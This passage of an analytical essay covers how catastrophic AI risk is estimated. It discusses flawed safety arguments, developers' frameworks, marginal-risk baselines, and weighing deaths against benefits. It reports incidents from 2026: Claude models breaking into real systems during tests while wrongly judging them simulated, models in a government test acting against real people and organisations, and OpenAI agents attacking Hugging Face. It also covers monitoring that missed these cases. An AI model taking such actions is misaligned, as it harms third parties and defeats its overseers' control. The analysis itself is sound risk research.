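|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |
| 0.1% | 0.109% | 1.09 times |
| 1% | 1% | None |

The correction therefore matters little for Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year for epidemics, but a lot for an extinction risk of one in a million. Survey answers may need less correction than calculations, because forecasters may already have allowed for the chance that they are wrong.

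Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty about an extremely low estimate should raise it, because the true risk could be lower but nearly every other possible value is higher. They also apply this argument to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion and their method would raise it to one in a million, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

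### How often are such arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical research papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic when lives depend on it. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time.

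The more steps an argument has, the more chances there are for an error. One analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had a less than two in a billion chance per year of creating a dangerous form of matter. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

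The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without correcting for survivor bias, which also affects estimates of natural extinction risk. Their corrected limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original limit.

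An extremely small figure is a reason to question how it was reached. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so we can learn almost nothing about the total risk from the figure.

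Much more than 1% of developers' risk reports probably contain flaws. Anthropic's February report rated four kinds of risk, and within six months serious problems had emerged in the arguments for two of the ratings. METR found that the evidence on automated research did not support the rating of "very low", partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic withdrew its "very low" rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

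### The risk if the argument fails is a guess

The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows P(X | ¬A). Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate. In the developer's example, a value of 10% would make the total risk one in 1,000, while a value of 0.01% would make it one in 500,000, only twice the developer's figure. The formula can therefore give almost any answer from about the developer's figure to one far higher.

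The guess also depends on whether "flaw" means any error that a reviewer would want corrected, most of which are harmless, or only an error that hides a real danger, which is rarer and much more serious. A 50% chance of a flaw with a 0.02% risk adds as much as a 1% chance of a flaw with a 1% risk. Multiplying the high rate of ordinary errors by the high risk from the worst ones would exaggerate the total.

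Anthropic's report gives a bad argument for a conclusion that may well be right. METR's reviewers said they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if they had had only its report to go on. They accepted that the risk was very low because other evidence, including METR's own tests, showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own in key fields. When an argument for a low estimate fails, the estimate should be based on the remaining evidence, which may still support a low risk.

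A second, independent argument can therefore greatly reduce the total. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. The developer's total then falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000. Ord and colleagues praise the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining independent arguments that black holes would decay, that any stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Anthropic's arguments about misalignment are less independent, because most of them assume that its models cannot act covertly.

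### What ten quiet years would show

Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that an estimate near zero is right. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a written test. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would, after those ten years, be only about 53% confident in the lower one.

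| Years without an epidemic | Chance at 0.3% a year | Chance at 1.5% a year | Confidence in the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 53% |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 65% |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 77% |
| 250 | 47% | 2% | 95% |

A single epidemic would be much more informative. An epidemic is five times as likely in any year at the higher rate, so one would shift the odds as far toward that rate as 133 quiet years would shift them toward the lower one. The table also assumes a constant risk, although developers replace their models every few months. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

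Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate against smaller and more common disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 visible failed attempts for every one that caused an epidemic. There would then be 0.06 failed attempts a year at the lower rate and 0.3 at the higher one. The chance of seeing none in ten years would be 55% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one, so seeing none would be strong evidence for the lower rate. This check works only if investigators notice most attempts and know roughly how many failures to expect for each success.

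### What went wrong in 2026

Failures of tests and safeguards are more common than catastrophes, so they provide evidence sooner. They are mostly evidence of how reliable the safety arguments are, and much weaker evidence of how often a failure would lead to mass deaths.

Axios reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests had become so easy that they no longer measured its models' progress. This removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that the models are dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has some dangerous ability. If a test that detects the ability 95% of the time finds no sign of it, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the test can no longer tell dangerous models from safe ones, the chance stays at 10% unless other evidence lowers it.

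The misuse filter that failed for eleven months was meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while it was off, and the system that should have recorded suspicious conversations was off too. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from contractors who were deliberately testing the models. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

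This evidence should hardly change estimates of the harm already done. It should have more effect on estimates of how well safeguards work, because gaps in a good filter's coverage can greatly increase the share of dangerous requests that get through. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, 1% get through. If a tenth of the dangerous requests never reach the filter, 10.9% get through, about eleven times as many. Nobody knows what share of dangerous requests passed through the contractors' platforms, and it may have been tiny. But Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

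The cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests also went unnoticed at first. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar says the earliest case happened in April and the company missed it for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, the model reasoned that its action would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then wrongly concluded that it was simulated.

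These misses are evidence against an argument that relies on staff noticing bad behaviour. Suppose an analyst thought it equally likely that Anthropic's monitoring caught 80% of such cases or only 20%. If the first three cases were independent, missing all of them would raise the probability of the 20% figure from 50% to 98%. They all happened in the same kind of test, so it is safer to count them as a single miss, which still raises the probability to 80%.

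Models have also attacked real targets in a government test. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, says that Britain's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times in July with several models, after removing normal safeguards and deliberately providing internet access. In ten runs (8%), a model acted on its own against real people or organisations. Anyone who had put the chance of such behaviour under those conditions at one in a thousand per run should now put it at several per cent. The result does not give a rate for ordinary use, where safeguards are on, and none of the actions came close to a catastrophe.

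A discovered flaw suggests that others remain, which raises the estimate of future risk, but the developer can reduce that risk by fixing the flaw it found. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after the incidents, the company paused some riskier training for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. These steps should improve detection, but no record yet shows by how much. In April, Anthropic had already admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

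The failures justify raising the estimated chance that a safety argument is flawed well above 1%. They give much less reason to raise the estimated chance of catastrophe when an argument is flawed, since none of them caused mass harm. Similarly, Mowshowitz (thezvi) would rate the risk "low" instead of "very low" even if he accepted all of Anthropic's main claims about misalignment, because the whole way of thinking about the risk might be wrong.

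### Threats that nobody has listed

A safety argument can also fail by leaving something out. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that five companies' frameworks, the documents that set out how developers will manage severe risks, have this flaw. They reviewed the versions in force in early 2025. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI.

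Their main complaint is that the companies list particular dangers and guard against those, without estimating the total risk. Anthropic, for example, promised to show that it had left out no threat with substantial risk. Yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood risk should be given a wide range, and that leaving it out amounts to treating it as zero.

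They also say the frameworks don't account enough for tests that miss a dangerous ability. A test shows what a model did under certain conditions, so it sets a minimum for what the model can do, and users may later find ways to make it do more. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, how often it expects tests and safeguards to fail, and how much remaining risk it will accept.

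Some of the criticism is out of date, because Anthropic's August report rates the harm that safeguards would miss and names ways its argument could fail. But it still rates misalignment in words rather than numbers. Collman and colleagues accept that any numbers would be guesses, but say companies should publish them anyway and then update them. That would make disagreements easier to see, although a numerical guess at an unlisted risk can look more precise than it is. They also think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, but gaps in the frameworks are far from enough to establish that.

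*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the list of possible catastrophes longer. It divides them into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Analysts who use only the historical record give the last two groups no weight. Under the proposal, one team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process. American insurers already estimate what they would lose in hypothetical terrorist attacks for a government programme.

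Keeping the two jobs separate should stop writers from treating a vivid story as a likely one, so Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. But underwriters would have no loss records for most of the scenarios, and small habits in how they assign probabilities could determine the total. If nobody would assign a probability below 1 in 10,000 a year, 50 separate scenarios would add up to at least 0.5% a year, however unlikely they really were. The process also doesn't directly measure the risk from scenarios nobody has imagined.

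Developers could test their lists of threats against later incidents, since a list that keeps missing real incidents probably misses some serious threats too. Anthropic's February report would have failed this test on the filter gap. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's misalignment section also excludes honest mistakes, but he thinks most of the harm was incidental in the failures at OpenAI that led to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

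### Would this rule out every technology?

Critics of this reasoning object that nobody can prove anything completely safe. If a remote chance of a mistaken argument were enough to stop a project, people could not even drop a pencil, since they cannot rule out that it would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two imaginary risks cancel out.

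The small chances that a frontier model will cause or prevent a catastrophe do not simply cancel, because people can describe how the model might help an attacker or escape control. But withholding a model can also do harm, for instance if it would have helped researchers make later models safer. The argument for withholding it can be flawed, just as an estimate near zero can, so a fair comparison allows for mistakes in both.

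*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action by claiming that a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for all future AI, for which surveyed researchers gave a median of 5%, but it is weaker for a single model, whose share could be one in a million or less.

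The paper also compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to go on, but someone still had to decide whether to launch, using the judgement of people who knew the shuttle. A developer deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position.

Developers do not claim certainty either. Anthropic told investors in October that it could not guarantee its safety measures would prevent catastrophic outcomes, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic предупредила инвесторов, что её ИИ может представлять угрозу для человечества* (2026). Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to warn about almost anything, so this warning should barely change an estimate.

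Ord and colleagues ask that the chance of a flaw in a safety argument, multiplied by the risk if there is one, be small enough for the stakes, which is a weaker demand than certainty. They illustrate this with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the Large Hadron Collider. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if there was a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low, but that further independent arguments and checks could.

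## Compared with what, and when do small increments become too much?

A limit on expected deaths is easier to apply to one particle collider than to a frontier model. The model joins many others that may already help attackers or evade control, so its developer has to decide whether to count only the risk it adds to theirs. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available.

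### What each baseline hides

Righetti estimates a 0.15% yearly risk of an epidemic started by an individual or very small group. If each of ten releases raised the risk by a fifth of its level before that release, the yearly risk would reach 0.15% × 1.2^10, or 0.93%.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Points added by this release | Points added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
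| Third | 0.26% | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Fifth | 0.37% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Eighth | 0.64% | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Tenth | 0.93% | 0.15 | 0.78 |

Each of these releases increases a small risk by 20% against a post-AI baseline, but the ten together increase it sixfold against a pre-AI baseline. The tenth release alone adds slightly more risk than existed before the first. The Frontier Model Forum calls this pattern "risk creep".

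Small increments are easy to miss in trials of ordinary size. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the novices working without AI models completed the core laboratory tasks. By that trial's statistical standards, detecting a 20% improvement on that rate would take about 6,600 people in each group, while detecting a sixfold improvement would take about 22. Ten successive 20% improvements compound to about sixfold, but a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could run ten honest trials of ordinary size without detecting any of the improvements.

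Comparing a new model with a pre-AI baseline doesn't show how much withholding that model would reduce the risk. Suppose the risk was 0.15% before AI, other companies' models have already raised it to 0.93%, and the new model would raise it to 0.95%. The increase over the pre-AI baseline is 0.80 percentage points, but withholding the new model would prevent only 0.02 points of it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI, and that it could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards.

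A developer needs the post-AI baseline to estimate what its own release would change if everyone else carried on as before, while a government needs the pre-AI baseline to estimate how much danger AI has added altogether. Developers could report both, but the review of their policies found that developers were inconsistent about which one they used.

### Which baseline developers use

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

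Some companies mix baselines. Anthropic compared a model's dangerous abilities with what was possible in 2023, and OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. But both companies let competitors' behaviour affect which safeguards they required. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools available now, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, but doesn't say whether those tools include other companies' models.

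Meta's 2025 framework went furthest towards a post-AI baseline. A model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if either of two models would be enough for an attack, neither is critical, because the attack could happen with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

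### When a competitor relaxes first

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it has to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

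Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of some measures depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September but may still lower its security if public models with much the same abilities have weaker security.

A sensible argument for such clauses is that an expensive filter on a developer's own model may prevent very little if a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. But the argument depends on what attackers know and how easily they can switch models.

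Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies each let through 1% of dangerous requests. One then weakens its filter and lets through 50%. The other four respond by relaxing theirs to 45%, still stricter than the first. If every attacker can find and use the weakest model, half of the requests get through whether or not the four relax. If attackers are spread evenly over the five companies, 10.8% of requests get through before the four relax and 46% afterwards.

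Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers would all use the weakest model. Attackers may not know which one it is, and may find an open-weight model harder to run than a familiar product. They may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

The argument hardly applies to accidents and loss of control, because no attacker is choosing between models. A second model that might escape adds its own chance of escaping, and Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might share code and strategies. Lesser harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

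Checking the facts is hard too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A company that struggles to assess its own model will know less about a competitor's, because the competitor may keep its safeguards secret and exaggerate the model's abilities in its publicity. The company also saves money if it concludes that the competitor's model is dangerous and badly protected, so its mistakes are likely to favour that conclusion.

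Standards could erode even if each assessment is accurate. One careless company could prompt many others to relax their safeguards at once, or each company could make small changes that nobody adds up. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective, but the minimum this sets depends on the least careful competitor's standards.

Other industries use relative standards differently. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing practice, which keeps standards from falling. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

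Companies do sometimes accept a disadvantage without waiting for others. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and did not make the pause conditional on competitors pausing too. It also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

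Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they could not. But a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would then be small.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. The version in force from July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation has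 not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Two of the new commitments could still delay a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will at least match their precautions and delay if necessary. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably when the total risk would be highest. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but that is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

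The revision also sets rules for marginal risk. If Anthropic decides that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules would at least stop Anthropic from using a post-AI baseline to avoid disclosing a high total risk.

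In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI first reacted badly to the revision and then warmed to it. They point out that Anthropic's default used to be strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did less. The default is now weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new disclosures.

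They still prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. Under the old footnote, the company could have gone ahead by claiming that its marginal risk was small, so it had an incentive to make that claim even when it was false. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. But they argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

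Mowshowitz (thezvi) is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He finds almost nothing in the policy that would prevent a release, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a strong argument. He also thinks a company needs to commit firmly to maintaining its practical ability to pause, or it may not be ready to pause when it wants to. Both readings are compatible with the text, which requires Anthropic to disclose more than before but leaves outsiders less to hold it to.

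### Who is responsible for the total?

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. They compare a developer to a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the first is no less wrong to continue. They add that only three to ten companies build frontier models, so dividing the total risk among them would reduce the figure for each company at most about tenfold, which is unlikely to make an unacceptable risk of extinction acceptable.

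The laboratory example is a good argument against careless laboratories, but it does not show that marginal risk is the wrong measure. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two together have a 21.4% chance. The second adds ten percentage points, so it would also be unacceptable if judged by marginal risk.

Marginal risk misleads much more when the risks overlap. In the earlier example, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe, and it determines the outcome because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from following.

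| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Because the three developers are identical, each can truthfully claim that the risk would fall by only 2.88 points if it alone withdrew. Those claims add up to 8.64 points, so no developer takes responsibility for the other 80.64 points, which make up nine-tenths of the risk.

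One way to divide the total is to average each developer's contribution over every order in which the three could have arrived. Economists call this average a Shapley value. Each developer is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3, or 29.76 points. The three shares add up to the total of 89.28 points.

A developer deciding whether to withdraw from the race by itself should still use 2.88, if withdrawing would not affect the others. If the three are negotiating a joint halt, the relevant figure is 89.28. But if one developer's withdrawal had even a 10% chance of persuading the other two to stop, it would reduce the risk by 11.5 points on average, four times the marginal figure. Estimates of marginal risk usually leave out this influence on other companies, including the possibility that a new entrant makes them all hurry.

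When the risks are small and independent, the last increments, meaning the risk each developer adds to that from all the others, sum to almost the total risk. If each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2.97%, and the three last increments sum to 2.94 percentage points. But if all three use the same flawed technique, and any one of them would be enough to cause the disaster, each last increment is zero, however large the total risk is.

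Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every operator liable for failing to protect him. A developer that recognises a risk, adds safeguards and then weakens them because of a competitor could be in a worse legal position, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

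Defenders of companies such as Anthropic reply that the critics have misunderstood the companies' reasoning. They say people at these companies consider their work acceptable because they think taking part improves the chance of a good outcome, not because it adds only a little risk. That is a claim about benefits, and it needs its own evidence.

### Limits from other industries

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have set numerical limits, but it took time. American nuclear regulators once argued that even the worst reactor accident would have practically no consequences, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that severe accidents were unlikely enough. The first systematic estimate of that risk was published in 1975 and fiercely criticised,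 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of it in 1979. But it was right that seemingly minor faults were a major source of risk, and such faults led to the accident at Three Mile Island that same year.

The commission's benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is now a chance of less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. For aircraft, American regulators require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this limit to once in 114,155 aircraft-years.

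The main published estimates of how much AI adds to the annual risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths run from about 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, which is 10 to 120 times the reactor figure. But the reactor limit applies to one reactor, while the AI estimates cover the whole world. If 400 reactors all operated exactly at the limit, the chance of core damage somewhere would be 3.9% a year, which is more than any of those estimates. However, core damage does not necessarily kill anyone, unlike an epidemic of this size.

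Expected deaths make a fairer comparison. Suppose airliners fly 100 million hours a year and each crash kills 200 people. A type of failure that occurred exactly at the limit would cause one crash every ten years on average, or 20 expected deaths a year. The limit applies separately to each type of failure, so airliners with 100 types could meet the limit for each one and still cause 2,000 expected deaths a year.

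If every epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the AI increments would add 100 to 1,200 expected deaths a year, which is between those two figures. With the larger epidemics that Righetti considers, his median estimate is 12,000 extra deaths a year, and Greenblatt's rough figure for open-weight models is 100,000. Both are well above even the looser reading of the aviation limit. They concern AI that gives attackers significant help without adequate safeguards, so they do not show that any particular model now on sale exceeds that limit.

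Passengers also choose to fly and benefit from the flight, whereas an epidemic would kill people who never used AI. Society may reasonably demand a lower risk from a technology whose victims did not choose it. And aviation regulators can check their calculations against millions of actual flights, while nobody can check an AI company's estimate of pandemic risk this way.

### Capping each release or capping the total

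A regulator could limit how much risk each new model adds, or limit how far the total may rise. The two limits would have very different results for the ten releases in the first table. If no single release may add more than 0.1 percentage points, the regulator allows the first seven, which raise the yearly risk from 0.15% to 0.54%, and blocks the eighth. If the total may rise no more than 0.1 points above the pre-AI baseline, the regulator blocks the third release, even though that release would add only 0.04 points.

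Companies could also avoid the first rule by releasing models in smaller steps. If they split the same progress into 20 steps, each raising the risk by about 9.5% of its previous level, the total again reaches 0.93%. No step adds more than 0.08 points, so the regulator stops none of them. Limiting how much risk a company may add in a year would prevent this, but ten companies could each use the full allowance.

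A cap on the total avoids both weaknesses, but somebody must divide the allowance between companies and decide what happens when it runs out. If the first companies use all of it, later ones can't release anything that adds risk, even if their models are safer. A regulator could make room by requiring better safeguards on old models, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

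The regulator would also need a rule for uncertainty. Righetti's interval for the increment runs from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, so a limit of one point could permit or forbid the same system depending on which part of the interval the regulator uses. The review of baselines does not propose a number, but it recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

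### Weighing deaths against benefits

Neither kind of cap accounts for a model's benefits. Anthropic promises to explain in its Risk Reports whether it believes its models' benefits justify their risks. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, says that companies should not decide alone what balance is acceptable and that the public should take part.

To justify the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's scenario, an AI system without safeguards would have to save more than 12,000 lives a year or produce more than $100 billion a year in other benefits, based on the value American agencies place on a life. It could conceivably do so. Grilo estimates that natural epidemics kill an average of about 2.4 million people a year, so helping researchers prevent 0.5% of those deaths would offset the 12,000 extra deaths. If the average of Righetti's simulation is nearer 50,000 extra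 deaths than 12,000, the system would have to prevent about 2%.

Developers have to measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. Suppose existing models already save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, and a new one would raise this to 10,500. A developer that counts only the risk its model adds can claim only the extra 500 lives. Comparing added risk with total benefits would make almost any release look worthwhile.

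Passing this test does not mean that a release is the best choice, because the developer could also release the model with better safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings $300 billion in benefits and $100 billion in expected harm. Releasing it is $200 billion better than withholding it. If $20 billion of safeguards would prevent $90 billion of the harm, releasing it with them is $270 billion better than withholding it. The developer should therefore justify leaving out any further safeguard, as well as the release itself.

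Safeguards can require a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models. The benefits can also be large. If model safeguards and DNA screening removed nine-tenths of the added risk, as experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected, they would prevent 10,800 of the 12,000 deaths a year in Righetti's estimate.

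Money is a poor measure of some of the losses. Agencies base the monetary value they assign to a life on small risks to many separate people, but an epidemic that killed millions at once could also damage hospitals, food supplies and governments. The people who bear the risk may also get little of the benefit. A release that makes shareholders richer and puts other people in more danger can still show a net benefit when everyone's gains and losses are added up.

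### Tiny chances of vast losses

The use of expected deaths is more disputed when the chance is tiny and the loss enormous. A one in a billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths among people now alive. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 16 quadrillion years of future life equals 200 trillion lives of 80 years. If those lives count fully, the same chance amounts to an expected loss of 200,000 lives. A model that was certain to save 100,000 people would then be unacceptable if it added that chance.

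Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if it lets any probability of a prize or loss, however small, outweigh a certainty when the prize or loss is large enough. Many people take this as a sign that the rule is flawed, since anyone who follows it is open to Pascal's mugging.

Defenders of expected value answer that ordinary safety rules also rely on tiny probabilities. A seat belt has perhaps a one in ten million chance of saving a life on a short drive, and governments still require people to wear one. But people take billions of drives, so the number of lives saved ends up close to the expected number, which is in the thousands. Humanity can become extinct only once, so nobody can observe an average loss over many cases.

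Another option is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This has the same problem as a limit on each release. If 1,000 decisions each add a 0.9 in a million chance of extinction, each one falls below the cutoff, but together they add 0.09%, or about 7 million expected deaths among people now alive. Applying the cutoff to all 1,000 decisions together would avoid this, but people would have to agree on which decisions to group. For AI, they could group one company's models, one year's releases or the whole technology, and each choice gives a different answer.

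People can also limit the weight they give future generations, for example by treating extinction as ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then count as 80 deaths instead of 200,000. This keeps extinction important without letting it outweigh everything else, though the factor of ten is arbitrary.

Most published increments are large enough to matter however this dispute is resolved. Adding 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means 400 more expected deaths a year, even if people not yet born are left out. The dispute matters far more when the chance of extinction rises by four in a trillion. That increase means 0.03 expected deaths among people now alive, but 800 if all 200 trillion future lives are counted.
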